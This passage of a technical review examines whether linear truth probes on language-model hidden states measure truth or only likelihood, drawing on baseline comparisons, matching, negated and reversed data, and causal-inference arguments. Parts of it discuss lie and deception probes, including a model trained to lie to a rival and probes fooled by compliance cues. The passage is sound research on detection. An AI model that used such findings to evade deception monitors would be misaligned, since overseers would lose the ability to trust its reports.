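| Llama, recall | .9712 | .9148 | .9752 | .0040 (.0014 to .0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | .8198 | .8292 | .8487 | .0289 (.0189 to .0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | .7465 | .7916 | .8061 | .0596 (.0447 to .0751) |

All four intervals exclude zero. On recall, the hidden states alone scored below the baseline but still improved it when added. They scored much higher alone on recall than on multiple choice, but adding them to the baseline helped far less on recall, partly because the recall baseline left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of .9826. If we divide each gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score of 1, the four gains are 14%, 14%, 16% and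 24%, which are much more alike than the raw figures.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, similarly recommends dividing results by the "headroom", the most that the extra information could add to the baseline. Garg trained small transformers on simulated sets of medical-style studies and then changed the kind of data. The conditional gain fell from .58 to .31, but the headroom also fell, from .62 to .33, so the representation still provided about 95% of what was available. Without the headroom, the smaller gain would have looked like a worse representation. For truth probes, nobody knows the exact headroom, since a perfect AUROC may be impossible.

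The gain also depends on what the baseline includes. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence signals from both the baseline and the combined model, the gain grew even though the combined model got worse. When they added the full response to Llama's multiple-choice baseline, the baseline's AUROC rose from .7465 to .7689, the combined model barely improved, and the gain fell from .0596 to .0387. Qwen usually answers with just a letter, so adding its full response made little difference.

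A low gain can also result from the choice of probe. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain from .0289 to .0045, with an interval that included zero. Both probes used the same hidden states and baseline.

### A large gain that shrinks

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a much larger gain over log-probability. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin gave it synthetic logic questions and trained a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of .758, while the mean and minimum log-probability of the same tokens reached only .515. The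 gain was .243, with an interval from .129 to .365.

That gain is exactly the difference between the two separate AUROCs, and Kirin explains why. The combined model first compressed the hidden states and the log-probability features together, using a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The hidden states had 24,576 dimensions, so the few log-probability features were nearly lost. On an earlier set of questions, they kept 0.011% of the weight. The experiment therefore in effect measured how far the probe beats the baseline, rather than what the probe adds to it.

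The same analysis on 1,164 new questions, all from the harder end of the range, gave a gain of .153 (.047 to .259). Kirin then compressed only the hidden states and added six properties of each question to the baseline: prompt length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The baseline's AUROC rose from .530 to .681, almost equal to the probe's .683. Combining the two gave .734, a gain of .053 over the baseline (−.006 to .109). Much of what the probe predicted could therefore be predicted from the question. But Kirin also changed the method of combining, so the added properties may not explain the whole drop from .153.

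To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. So the probe was detecting more than difficulty, but the extra signal was also present in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right. On the full set of 237 pairs, most of the probe's success came from cases where the wrong answer would state its conclusion sooner than the right one. Kirin suggests that the model may have been moving quickly toward a wrong answer.

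### A lead too small to confirm

Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with a stronger baseline. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A family counted as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the model's log-probability for the correct answer by at least 0.5. A drop of 0.5 cuts that probability by about 40%. The probe predicted sensitivity rather than truth, but a truth probe also has to predict better than the model's own uncertainty does.

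On 135 families, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of .760. That was well above the .651 of a classifier using the words of the prompt, but only .033 above the .727 of a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. The interval for the .033 difference ran from −.074 to .141.

To get this interval, Mishra and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of families, scored both predictors on each sample, and recorded the difference in AUROC. This pairing matters because an easy sample tends to raise both AUROCs, and checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores that. Even with pairing, 135 families were too few to confirm or rule out a lead of .033.

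They also combined nine measurements that do not use hidden states, including entropy, answer log-probability and prompt length. This baseline reached .705, lower than the .727 that entropy reached alone. Adding hidden states raised it to .772, a gain of .067 (−.001 to .137), but the combined baseline may have overfitted, in which case part of that gain only offset the drop from .727. The model with hidden states beat entropy alone by .045. Li and colleagues check for such overfitting by testing whether their combined baseline falls more than .02 below any of its parts, and it did not on either task for either model.

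### Adding log-probability to the probe

Grammaticality, like truth, correlates with likelihood but is a different property. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on six base models to tell 50,000 sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On three English benchmarks, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than mean log-probability per token did.

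The hidden states also contained a lot of information about log-probability. A linear regression on the activation at the last token explained 51% to 68% of the variance in mean log-probability, depending on the model. A regression on the activations at every token explained 55% to 73% of the variance in the running mean. Yet the rank correlations between probe scores and log-probability were only .09 to .47, and retraining the probes with log-probability as an extra input gave no consistent improvement.

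A layer can encode log-probability quite well without the probe's score depending heavily on it. When adding log-probability doesn't improve the probe, log-probability may be irrelevant to the property, or the activations may already supply whatever it contributes. In either case, we still don't know what the probe adds to log-probability. To find out, we have to start with log-probability and add the probe.

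The parallel between grammar and truth is also limited. Log-probability distinguished pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility better than the grammar probes did, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the probes respond to grammar in particular. A truth probe has to separate truth from plausibility itself, and false statements are usually grammatical, so we should not expect the separation to be as easy.

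### What makes a baseline fair

A probe is trained on labelled statements, so the baseline should be able to use the same labels. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from 50 labelled questions and used it to distinguish correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of .693. Log-probability reached .578 without any fitting. Fitting a logistic regression to log-probability alone would have left the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged unless it reversed the sign. Labels help the baseline when a researcher can use them to choose among several versions of log-probability, just as they help in choosing the best layer for a probe.

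The Gaborone example showed that the choice of version can reverse a comparison. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a baseline that doesn't depend on a single version. The baseline is a logistic classifier fitted to the mean, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of the token log-probabilities over a response. The minimum can pick up a single surprising word that the mean would hide, and the slope shows whether the text becomes more or less predictable as it goes on.

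Even unfitted baselines sometimes outperform probes. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 500 questions from TriviaQA. In the five largest, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, length-normalized confidence predicted wrong answers better than the best probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was .752 for confidence and .671 for the probe. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that neither method was consistently better when they compared attempts at the same programming problem. Their probe scored .842 on DiffuCoder-7B, against .838 for token entropy, and .677 on Qwen2.5-Coder, against .703 for log-probability. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 19 problems, and they chose the probe's layer on the same data they used to test it, which favours the probe.

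These comparisons show which signal is stronger alone, so the losing probes might still have added information to the baseline. Roy and colleagues also point out that a probe can work before the model has written anything, when there is no answer to compute a log-probability for. A probe that adds nothing once the answer is written could still be useful before then.

The mix of tasks can also affect the comparison. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 uncertainty scores on one model's answers to four sets of questions. In 66 of the 595 pairs of scores, one score had the higher AUROC within every set but the lower one when they pooled the sets in certain proportions. A pooled AUROC also compares correct answers from one set with wrong answers from another, so it can rise or fall because a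 score rates whole sets differently. Researchers can also report AUROCs within each task, or give the baseline each statement's task as an input.

A fair baseline also needs to include length and wording. Garg measured how well wording alone predicts whether the statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets are true, by training classifiers on words and short letter sequences without a language model. Garg calls the classifiers' accuracy the floor; guessing would give about .50.

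| Statements | Wording-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| One number is larger than another | .99 |
| One number is smaller than another | .97 |
| Spanish–English translation | .65 |
| Common claims | .62 |
| City and country | .46 |
| City and country, negated | .45 |

The number statements are easy to classify from wording alone because a classifier can learn which number words are large. A probe trained and tested on them could score .99 without showing that the model represents truth. In most of the other datasets, wording barely helps to separate true statements from false ones.

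A test on a different kind of statement from the training set is harder for a classifier to pass using wording alone. Garg trained the wording classifier on number statements and tested it on translations, where it scored .49. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored .97 on the same test for both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When trained on affirmative city statements and tested on their negations, the wording classifier scored .35, because cues it had learned now indicated the opposite label. The smaller model's probe scored .75 on this test and the larger model's only .37, so a probe that transfers well to one kind of statement can still fail on another.

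Log-probability can be a confound even when the wording floor is low. On the affirmative city statements, wording is no help, but log-probability alone reaches an AUROC of about .99 by the earlier estimate, so even a perfect truth probe could add only about .01. Researchers can therefore learn little about a truth probe from its incremental gain on statements like these, however carefully they build the baseline.

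## The case for changing the data: matched and reversed statements

A regression or a baseline comparison can show little on statements like Marks and Tegmark's, so some researchers prefer to change the statements. A probe that tracks only likelihood scores about .5 if true and false statements are equally likely to the model, and below .5 if the false ones are more likely. Neither result depends on a regression removing the right amount of log-probability.

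### Matching on log-probability

Matching is an old method in medicine and the social sciences. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, describes the aim as imitating a randomized experiment, by selecting treated and untreated groups with similar characteristics. For a truth probe, the two groups are the true and the false statements:

1. Choose one version of log-probability and compute it for every statement.
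2. For each true statement, find the unused false statement with the closest log-probability.
3. Keep the pair if the difference is within a set tolerance. Otherwise discard the true statement.
4. Check that the remaining true and false statements have similar log-probabilities.
5. Compute the probe's AUROC on the remaining statements, or count how often the true member of a pair scores higher.

Without a tolerance, even the nearest false statement could have a very different log-probability. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* gives a commonly recommended tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations of the log-odds of belonging to the treated group. When log-probability is the only variable and has the normal distributions assumed earlier, this tolerance equals 0.2 standard deviations of log-probability.

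A researcher can also sort the statements into bands of log-probability, compute an AUROC within each band and average the results. This keeps every statement in any band that contains both true and false statements, but in a wide band the true statements still have higher log-probability on average.

The check in step 4 matters because conclusions from matched groups are valid only if the groups are similar (Austin, 2009, *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*). The usual measure is the standardized difference, the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation. For truth probes, the AUROC of log-probability on the matched statements is easier to interpret, and should be close to .5.

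The cost is the discarded statements. With equal numbers of true and false statements and normal distributions, the overlap between the two groups limits how many a researcher can keep:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log-probability | Largest share that can be matched |
|---|---|---|
| Six topics in English | .39 | 67% |
| Worked example | .60 | 45% |
| City and country | .85 | 11% |
| Spanish–English translation | .95 | 0.2% |

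With about 350 translation statements, 0.2% is less than one pair.

### Differences that matching leaves or creates

Two statements with equal log-probability may not be equally plausible, because log-probability is a noisy measure of plausibility. Suppose true statements are on average 1.5 standard deviations more plausible than false ones, and noise makes up 20% of the variance in log-probability within each group. Take a true and a false statement with the same log-probability. Because the true one comes from the more plausible group, noise is more likely to have lowered its log-probability and raised that of the false one. If we measured both again with a different model, each would tend to move back toward its own group's average, an effect called regression to the mean.

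With these numbers, matching removes 80% of the gap in plausibility and leaves 0.3 standard deviations. A probe that measured plausibility perfectly and nothing else would have an AUROC of .86 before matching, and would still pick the true statement in 68% of pairs matched perfectly on the noisy measure. The balance check would find nothing wrong, because it uses the same measure. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns of a similar problem in health policy research, where matching on characteristics that vary over time can cause bias through regression to the mean. Regressing on the noisy measure would leave the same gap, so this problem is not a reason to prefer regression to matching.

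Matching can also create a new difference between true and false statements. In the first example, "Gaborone is in Botswana" had a summed log-probability of −16.0 and "Paris is in the Czech Republic" had −17.5, which could be close enough to form a pair. The true statement is unlikely because the city is rarely mentioned, and the false one because the country is wrong. A matched set full of such pairs has obscure cities in its true statements and famous ones in its false statements. The word-rarity measure in the earlier table of invented probes had an AUROC of .50 on the full data, but it would score the true statement higher in about 80% of perfectly matched pairs.

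A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the subject fixed and looking for a false version of the sentence that has about the same probability under the model as the true one.

### False statements chosen by perplexity

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, changed the data in a widely used collection of true and false statements by Azaria and Mitchell. The original false statements contain randomly chosen wrong values, and some are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion."

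For each true statement, Servedio and colleagues put every other value of the same property into the sentence and computed the perplexity of each version with the model they planned to probe. If the true version was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they assumed that the model didn't know the fact and dropped the statement. Otherwise, they drew a false version at random, favouring lower perplexity, from those whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true version. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the original false symbol was Cs and the new one was Tm.

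The 10% limit applies in only one direction, so a false version could be much more likely than the true one. False statements in the new data often had lower perplexity, so the dataset is partly reversed. The procedure left about 1,570 statements for Llama 2-7B and 1,600 for OPT-6.7B, another older open model.

The probe was a small neural network trained on all topics but one and tested on the remaining topic. The table shows its accuracy on layer 16 of Llama 2-7B.

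| Topic | Original data | New data, probe trained on original | New data, probe trained on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .917 | .894 | .930 |
| Inventions | .885 | .789 | .796 |
| Chemical elements | .701 | .680 | .662 |
| Animals | .788 | .584 | .632 |
| Companies | .867 | .777 | .827 |
| Average | .832 | .745 | .769 |

The probe still worked on most topics when likelihood no longer favoured the true statements, so it can't have relied on likelihood alone. The drop was largest for animals, where the original false statements, such as the one about the flying zebra, were probably easiest to spot. However, the new data contain only 116 animal statements, so an accuracy of .584 is barely distinguishable from guessing. On layer 20 of OPT-6.7B, that model's best layer, the average accuracy of the probe trained on the original data fell from .72 to .65.

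We can't attribute the whole drop to likelihood. Servedio and colleagues also removed some easy city statements, which would lower accuracy, and facts the models seemed not to know, which should raise it. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, and new data can shift all the scores up or down without making true and false statements harder to separate. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a probe that misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, even though its direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC would therefore have been more informative than accuracy in Servedio and colleagues' comparison.

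Servedio and colleagues then tested statements the models wrote themselves. They had each model answer trivia questions ten times and used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers. They kept only questions the model got right about half the time, so that correct and incorrect answers came from the same questions. Probes trained and tested on these answers had average accuracies of only .56 to .59 for Llama and .56 to .58 for OPT, depending on the layer, and adjusting the threshold did not help much.

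This result is only limited evidence against truth probes. Servedio and colleagues take a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model has the knowledge but sometimes hallucinates. The mixture could equally arise because the model finds two answers likely and has no information about which is right, in which case there may be no truth signal for a probe to find. Errors by GPT-4o mini would also pull the measured accuracy toward .50. Still, the results show that high accuracy on template sentences, even after controlling for perplexity, does not carry over to a model's own answers on questions it gets right only some of the time.

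### Likelihood without truth

Marks and Tegmark separated truth from likelihood another way, by building a dataset of text that is likely or unlikely but neither true nor false. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 snippets of up to 100 tokens and ended each one with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. A probe trained to tell these apart learns about likelihood without seeing any truth labels. As mentioned earlier, this probe sometimes did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones, especially on datasets where false statements tend to be more likely than true ones.

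Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text. That seems right, but the snippets differ only in the probability of the final token, which often depends on grammar or phrasing. A truth probe could still be using another kind of plausibility, such as how closely a city is associated with a country.

The likelihood direction also had a surprising effect on the models' own judgements. Marks and Tegmark added it to a model's activations while the model processed a false translation, then measured how far the model moved toward labelling the statement true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. They computed each direction below as a difference of means.

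| Data used to find the direction | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and unlikely text | .70 | .68 |
| City statements | .77 | .58 |
| City statements and their negations | .85 | .81 |

Although the likelihood direction is a poor classifier of truth, it had more effect in the larger model than the direction from affirmative city statements. (A likelihood direction found by logistic regression had much less effect, .05 and .18.) Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are so strongly correlated in the translation statements. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would test this explanation.

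Another option is to hold truth constant and vary plausibility. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares false statements that a historical figure would have believed (for Darwin, that the aether transmits light) with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The direction separating the two kinds was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's direction (cosine −.003), which suggests that the probe does not simply measure whether somebody might believe a statement. This is weak evidence, though, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and statements' scores along them can still be correlated.

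### Negation also changes polarity

Negated statements are the simplest reversed data, and researchers can use them for training as well as testing. If a probe's training data contain the city statements and their negations in equal numbers, naming the right country no longer predicts truth. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negations improved generalization, mainly on negated translations.

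The objection is that "not" changes a sentence's polarity, meaning whether it affirms or denies something, as well as its likelihood. *Truth is Universal* distinguishes a general truth direction from a polarity-sensitive one. True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction whether or not they contain "not", but along the polarity-sensitive direction they score higher in affirmative sentences and lower in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could use either direction.

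Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two depends on the layer. They trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative city statements. But on the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, meaning they almost always ranked a false statement above a true one. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

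Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer analysed in *Truth is Universal*, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Truth probes would therefore seem to fail on reversed data if tested only at layer 7, but not if tested only at a middle layer.

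A failure on negated data is also hard to interpret. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both name the country most associated with Paris, both are more probable than the same sentence with "Japan", and both score high on the polarity-sensitive direction. A probe that scores false negated statements above true ones could be relying on association, probability or the polarity-sensitive direction. A success is more informative, because a probe that relied entirely on any one of these would have failed.

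### Making lies likelier through the prompt

von Klinski and colleagues reversed likelihood without using negation. They wrote a question game in which the prompt gives a point for each factually wrong answer and none for a correct one. The model reads 16 rounds of simple questions such as "Is 10 an odd number?", most of them answered wrongly, followed by a new question. They then insert either the correct or the wrong answer and apply the probe. For Llama 3.3 70B, the wrong answer was likelier in all 100 pairs. Its average log-probability was −0.001, compared with −4.383 for the correct answer, which corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

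They used this test on nine versions of earlier truth, lie and deception probes. They also built a second test, for compliance with instructions. Its prompt is "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer with a single integer in square brackets. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

| What the probe was trained on | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
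|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, in chat format | 1.000 | .105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | .141 |
| True and false facts, as plain text | .982 | .070 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | .791 | .046 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | .720 | .393 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | .643 | .956 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts | .639 | .032 |
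| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | .588 | .069 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | .399 | .170 |

On the likelihood test, AUROCs ranged from .399 to 1.000. Both probes trained on true and false facts did very well, and their training data included negated statements, which break the usual link between truth and likelihood. But on Gemma 4 31B, the plain-text version reached only .592, while the chat version reached .999.

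The low scores are weaker evidence of a likelihood confound than they might seem. A probe that followed likelihood alone would score close to 0, and none did. An AUROC of .588 shows that the probe works poorly in this setting, but the cause could be the prompt, a long game that rewards wrong answers and is unlike ordinary text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested truth probes on statements that grew less like ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and concluded that the representations the probes read depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

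The high scores may be misleading too, because every question in the game comes with a line that gives the correct answer. A probe could score 1.000 by detecting whether the reply contradicts that line, even if it couldn't recognize a falsehood when the prompt doesn't include the correct answer.

The compliance results are much clearer. Eight of the nine probes scored below chance on Llama, seven of them at .170 or lower, so they consistently ranked wrong answers in the right format above correct answers in the wrong format. The ninth scored .956, probably because it tends to rank answers backwards, as it did on the main role-play data, where it scored .196. The unexpected bracket may also make the correct answer less likely, but that can't fully explain the failures, since three of the probes that failed had scored .982 or higher when likelihood was reversed.

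The failures are less uniform on other models. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts scored .989 on compliance. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least .990 on the likelihood and compliance tests, and on a third test in which a character privately holds a false belief. But it scored .171 on role-play data in which the true and false answers followed the same prompt, such as an instruction to be a conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of more confounds to find.

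### Training on statements where the cues conflict

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that separate truth from both likelihood and compliance. A third of the training examples are affirmative facts, a third are negated facts, and the rest are yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?". They inserted both answers to each question and labelled them by factual correctness. The model assigned more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability to the false answer it was told to give.

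On Llama, the new probe scored 1.000 on both the likelihood and the compliance test, as expected, because its training data were designed with these confounds in mind. The role-play data provide a better test, because the probe's training data contained no personas. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, the new probe's AUROC on Llama was .976, compared with .885 for the chat-format probe trained without the conflicting instructions. On Gemma 4, the two probes scored .988 and .215. The new probe was also trained on an extra topic, chemical symbols, but on Llama it did just as well without it.

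Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why the training data matter. In his experiments, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its prompt and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be detecting either one, and more data of this kind would not settle which. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the supposed answer must add up to 1.

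Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally cases had an average AUROC of .006 for the true bit on rival cases. Probes trained on both ally and rival cases reached 1.000 on the same activations. An AUROC far below chance therefore doesn't mean the model has stopped representing the truth. However, the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples. They may also be detecting a stored copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were perfect on ally cases scored .080 and .986 on the same rival cases.

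Likelihood and truth are rarely this inseparable, but a probe trained only on affirmative facts has a similar problem. Training only on reversed data would probably replace one shortcut with another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a Llama-3.3-70B probe trained on a dataset of "expectation inverted lying" had an AUROC of about .28 on five other kinds of truth, while a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Useful training sets seem to contain both kinds of data, so that no single shortcut predicts the labels.

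### Compared with regression

With well-matched data, researchers don't have to assume that the probe score varies linearly with log-probability, or extend a fitted line into a range with hardly any false statements. It also no longer matters whether they fit the line to all statements or only to false ones, because that choice affects the result only when truth and log-probability are correlated, and matching removes that correlation.

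Changing the data requires a strong assumption, that nothing else relevant changed along with the likelihood. Negating a statement also changes its polarity, and von Klinski and colleagues' game adds a scoring rule and a stated answer. Selecting statements by perplexity can favour particular words. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave some values low perplexity whatever the subject, so those values would appear often in false statements, and a probe could learn to recognize them. Testing on a topic left out of training, as they did, reduces this risk.

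Ravfogel and colleagues built a fully artificial world because natural text mixes truth with style, topic and word frequency. They could remove those confounds, but probability remains one because the correct attribute in their world is still more likely than any wrong one.

These new confounds are at least easier to investigate than a wrong regression model, because each construction has different ones. A probe that followed polarity would fail on negated statements, though polarity wouldn't affect its score in the question game. A probe that passed the game by reading the stated answer couldn't use that shortcut on negated city statements. Regression is still useful on constructed data. If matching leaves the true statements slightly more probable, a regression on the matched set has only that small difference to remove, so an error in its slope affects the scores much less.

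## The case against removing log-probability: it may carry the truth signal

Removing log-probability from a probe's scores may also remove some of the truth signal, because log-probability can be partly an effect of the knowledge that the probe is supposed to detect. A model that has learned that Gaborone is in Botswana will give "Botswana" a high probability after "Gaborone is in" because of that knowledge. The controls described so far instead treat log-probability as a rival explanation for the probe's success.

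### How truth could help a model predict text

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that models may learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In their news corpus, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled false in 0.09% of pairs, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the following text better by assigning less probability to the usual facts. In their toy world, where two neighbouring statements are either both correct or both random, this information can save up to one bit per pair.

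They also found signs of this in Llama 3 8B, an open model. After two false sentences, the correct last word of the next sentence had about 22% of the probability it had after two true ones. When they added the difference between the average true and average false activation at layer 11, the probability of the correct word tended to rise again.

The way Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model computes truth is a bigger problem for removing log-probability. The model compares the attribute it predicted with the attribute it then reads, and represents the statement as true if they match. The log-probability of the attribute measures much the same agreement, so subtracting it from a probe score would remove much of the truth signal. However, they don't expect large models to use exactly this mechanism. Their toy world also equates truth with the most frequent attribute in training, so it can't show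 how a model would represent a truth that most of its training text gets wrong.

### When plausibility drives the score

Whether an adjustment helps depends on what causes what, which can't be inferred from correlations alone. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) work through 18 small causal diagrams. They call a variable a good control if adjusting for it reduces the bias in an estimated effect, and a bad control if it increases the bias. For a truth probe, the effect to estimate is how a statement's truth changes the probe score, and log-probability is the possible control.

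Suppose the probe responds only to plausibility, and the true statements are more plausible because the researcher wrote the false ones by inserting random words. The score then correlates with truth only because of how the researcher built the dataset. Controlling for plausibility correctly removes the difference in scores between true and false statements. Adjusting for log-probability helps to the extent that log-probability measures plausibility.

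### When knowledge drives both

Suppose the model has learned which statements are true, and this knowledge raises both the probe score and the log-probability of true statements. Log-probability is then a proxy for the knowledge that connects truth to the score, so adjusting for it partly blocks the effect the researcher wants to measure. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias.

In the linear version of their diagram, let $a$ be the correlation between truth and the model's knowledge, and $k$ the correlation between that knowledge and log-probability. Adjusting for log-probability multiplies the coefficient of the score on truth by

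$$\frac{1-k^2}{1-a^2k^2}$$

Truth and log-probability correlate at .95 on the Spanish–English translation statements. If knowledge produces all of this correlation, $a \times k = .95$, and the share of the coefficient that remains depends on how closely the model's knowledge matches the labels:

| Correlation of knowledge with truth | Share of the coefficient left |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
| .99 | 81% |
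| .97 | 42% |
| .95 | 0% |

In every row, the score is related to log-probability only through the model's knowledge. Yet if the model's knowledge is slightly imperfect, removing log-probability could eliminate more than half of the apparent truth signal, and a researcher would probably conclude that the probe had mostly tracked likelihood.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they adjust for birth weight. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, analysed about 10 million US births. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies, and 2.03 times as likely after adjustment for birth weight. If smoking kills partly by impairing growth in the womb, birth weight reflects some of that harm, and 2.03 understates the effect of smoking. A larger sample would not reduce this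 bias.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge drives both log-probability and later judgements. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) likens writing an answer to recall and evaluating it afterward to recognition, two different computations that use the same knowledge. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The answer's log-probability predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of .76, and the stated confidence did so with an AUROC of .74. This is consistent with both signals drawing on the same knowledge, but the AUROCs could also be similar if both signals depended on how familiar the question was.

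### When log-probability comes after the probed layer

Some researchers probe the last token of a question, before the model has written its answer. The later layers then use the probed activation to compute a probability for the answer's first token, so log-probability is partly an effect of what the probe measures. In a regression of probe score on truth, that makes log-probability an effect of the outcome, which Cinelli and colleagues class as a bad control. Suppose truth correlates with the score at .80, the score correlates with log-probability at .70, and truth affects log-probability only through the score. Adjusting for log-probability then lowers the coefficient on truth from .80 to .59.

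The adjustment is still valid for testing whether truth has any effect on the score, because the adjusted coefficient is zero when there is no effect. But this requires that truth affect log-probability only through the score, and a model can represent truth along many directions that the probe doesn't read. If truth also affects log-probability by another route, a score unrelated to truth can become related to it after adjustment, as the measure of word rarity described earlier did.

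The usual truth-probing setup mostly avoids this structure. The probe reads the activation at the final full stop, after the model has computed a probability for every token of the statement at earlier positions. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so that activation can't change those probabilities.

The probed activation can affect the probability of the words that follow. When Marks and Tegmark subtracted a truth direction from the activations of true statements about translations, LLaMA-2-13B labeled the statements false almost as confidently as it labeled genuinely false ones (.97 on their scale from 0 to 1). A researcher who adjusted for the probability of the word "TRUE" after the statement would therefore be adjusting for an effect of the probed activation.

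### Asking for the direct effect

A defender of the adjustment could reply that the overcontrol is intentional. The researcher already knows that the score separates true from false statements, and wants to know whether truth affects it other than through likelihood. Cinelli and colleagues agree that adjusting for an intermediate variable is appropriate for estimating a direct effect like this one.

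However, the adjustment then requires that nothing unmeasured affects both log-probability and the score, and a city's familiarity could easily affect both. As with matched pairs, among equally likely statements, the true ones tend to name more obscure cities, so a score that rises with familiarity will rank them too low. Similarly, among low-weight babies, those of smokers had lower mortality than those of non-smokers, perhaps because the non-smokers' low-weight babies more often had more dangerous problems, such as birth defects.

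A high correlation between truth and log-probability magnifies this bias. Suppose truth has no direct effect on the score, and familiarity has standardized effects of .2 on log-probability and .3 on the score. With a correlation of .95 between truth and log-probability, the formula from Cinelli and colleagues gives an adjusted coefficient on truth of

$$-\frac{.95 \times .2 \times .3}{1-.95^2} = -.58$$

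The numerator is only .057, but dividing by .0975 makes it about ten times as large. Two small effects of familiarity are enough to make the score look strongly negatively related to truth.

### What a correlation of .95 leaves

Even without a third factor, the translation statements leave very little to measure. The table shows three invented scores on statements where truth and log-probability correlate at .95. Noise unrelated to anything else lowers the second score's correlation with truth to .95, and the third score's correlation with log-probability to .95.

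| Score | Raw AUROC | Partial correlation | Semipartial correlation | Residualized AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth label itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | .31 | .68 |
| Truth plus noise | 1.00 | .69 | .22 | .62 |
| Log-probability plus noise | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | .50 |

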